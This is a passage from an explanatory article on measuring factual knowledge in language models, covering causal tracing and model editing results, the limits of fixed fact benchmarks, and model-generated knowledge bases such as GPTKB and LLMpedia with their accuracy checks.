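Other tests support the conclusion more strongly. Hase and colleagues tried four editing methods on five tasks, such as erasing a fact or making the model more confident about it. Across these combinations, the choice of layer explained 58.5% of the variation on average. This left much more for tracing to explain, but tracing added at most 3.2 percentage points. The link was clearest when they fine-tuned the model to give the right answer despite noise in the subject's name, a task that closely resembles tracing and has little practical use.

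The result is less damaging to Meng and colleagues' account than it may seem. They had suggested that any of the middle MLPs could store a given fact equally well, which would explain why edits succeed in so many layers. Their evidence also came from averages over many facts. Hase and colleagues agree that tracing has helped to show what these MLPs do. But a successful edit at one layer does not prove that the original fact was stored there, since an edit at another layer would usually have worked too.

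Hase and colleagues describe CounterFact and zsRE as testing "a basic form of factual knowledge" and warn that other forms may give different results.

### What a fixed list of facts makes possible

The benchmark builders' filters helped make these experiments possible. To swap Michael Jordan for Pelé, Sen Sharma and colleagues needed two subjects that fit the same sentence and had different answers. Oji and colleagues could remove a fact from the training data only because they had written down its subject, its object and the spellings of both.

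A fixed list of facts lets researchers compare models on the same questions. If one model scores 40% and another 60%, the difference doesn't come from the choice of facts. When each fact has a single recorded object, researchers can also measure the probability a model assigns to that object before and after they change one part of the model. An open question such as "What do you know about Michael Jordan?" has no single answer whose probability they could track, and people may disagree about which answers are good.

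These reasons strongly support using simple facts to test a mechanism, but they give less support for treating the results as a survey of everything a model has learned, because the results cover only the facts that someone thought to include in the list.

### Letting a model supply the facts

In *Enabling LLM Knowledge Analysis via Extensive Materialization* (2024), Hu and colleagues call this problem availability bias. Psychologists use the term for people's tendency to judge how common something is by how easily examples come to mind. A researcher who chooses the questions may similarly overlook whole areas of a model's knowledge.

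An alternative is to have the model generate the facts. The database GPTKB was built this way. A program asked GPT-4o-mini for triples about Vannevar Bush, an American engineer. The model picked out the named people, places and things among the objects of those triples, and the program asked for triples about each of them, repeating the process with each new set of answers.

According to *Foundations of LLM Knowledge Materialization* (2025), the run took 27 hours, cost $3,500 and produced 101 million triples about 2.9 million entities. The triples use 567,000 relations, compared with LAMA's 41. Many of the 567,000 are probably different wordings of the same relation, so the true gap is smaller but still very large.

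Hu, Nguyen and colleagues (2025) built a database of 100 million triples from GPT-4.1 for $14,000, described in *GPTKB v1.5*. *GPTKB 2.0* (2026) describes a version that does more to distinguish entities with the same name. It has 38.4 million triples, 1.6 million entities and about 208,000 relations.

*LLMpedia* (Saeed and Razniewski, 2026) applied the method to whole encyclopedia articles. The model writes an article on Vannevar Bush with links to other subjects, then writes articles on those subjects. GPT-5-mini produced about a million articles this way.

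Another language model extracted up to ten claims from each article in a sample and compared the claims with Wikipedia or selected websites. It classed each claim as supported, contradicted or unverifiable. In the table, the distance is the number of links from the article on Bush.

| Sample | Articles checked | Supported | Contradicted | Unverifiable |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One link away | 10 | 94.0% | 2.0% | 4.0% |
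| Three links away | 168 | 80.3% | 0.6% | 19.1% |
| Six links away | 102 | 56.0% | 1.0% | 43.0% |
| Random sample, subjects on Wikipedia | 567 | 68.4% | 1.2% | 30.5% |
| Random sample, subjects not on Wikipedia | 311 | 57.6% | 0.6% | 41.8% |

The last two rows come from a random sample of 1,000 articles, 433 of which had no matching Wikipedia article. The check suggests that more than half of the claims about such subjects are true. If so, a benchmark built from Wikipedia leaves out a substantial amount of what GPT-5-mini can recall.

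Saeed and Razniewski argue that the unverifiable claims mainly reflect knowledge that the available sources can't confirm, since the share of contradicted claims stays below about 2% at every distance. But an invented detail will often be unverifiable too. If a model makes up the year a little-known engineer joined a company, Wikipedia is unlikely to contain a sentence that contradicts it. For subjects on Wikipedia, the share of claims that are true could be anywhere between 68.4% and almost 99%.

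They also contrast the 68.4% with scores above 90% on MMLU, a multiple-choice test, and attribute the gap to how questions are chosen for such tests. The two figures measure different things, because in a multiple-choice test the right answer appears among the options and there is no category for claims that nobody could check.

Having a model supply the facts introduces its own biases:

- **The starting point and language.** The first GPTKB run began with one American engineer and used only English. Saeed and Razniewski cite evidence that changing the starting point matters no more than repeating the run, but this doesn't address the effect of the language.
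- **The model's own filtering.** GPT-5-mini decided which links deserved an article. This step reduced about 2.3 million candidates to 1.65 million, so the model's judgement partly replaced the researcher's.
- **Shared names.** LLMpedia can merge two places called Dresden if the model writes both names without any further detail.
- **A single attempt.** The model writes each article once, and a fact that it leaves out may still be one it could recall.

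Saeed and Razniewski ran the same process with GPT-5-mini, DeepSeek-V3 and Llama 3.3, and compared the first 120,000 subjects from each. Only 7.3% of the combined subjects appeared in all three lists, which is about 17% of each list. They take this as evidence that the models' knowledge differs. The result shows that the models generate different subjects, but a model may be able to answer many questions about a subject it never generated.

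Saeed and Razniewski suggest combining the two approaches by also asking a model targeted questions about the subjects in its articles. This would show whether the model left out a fact because it could not recall it or because it wrote about something else.
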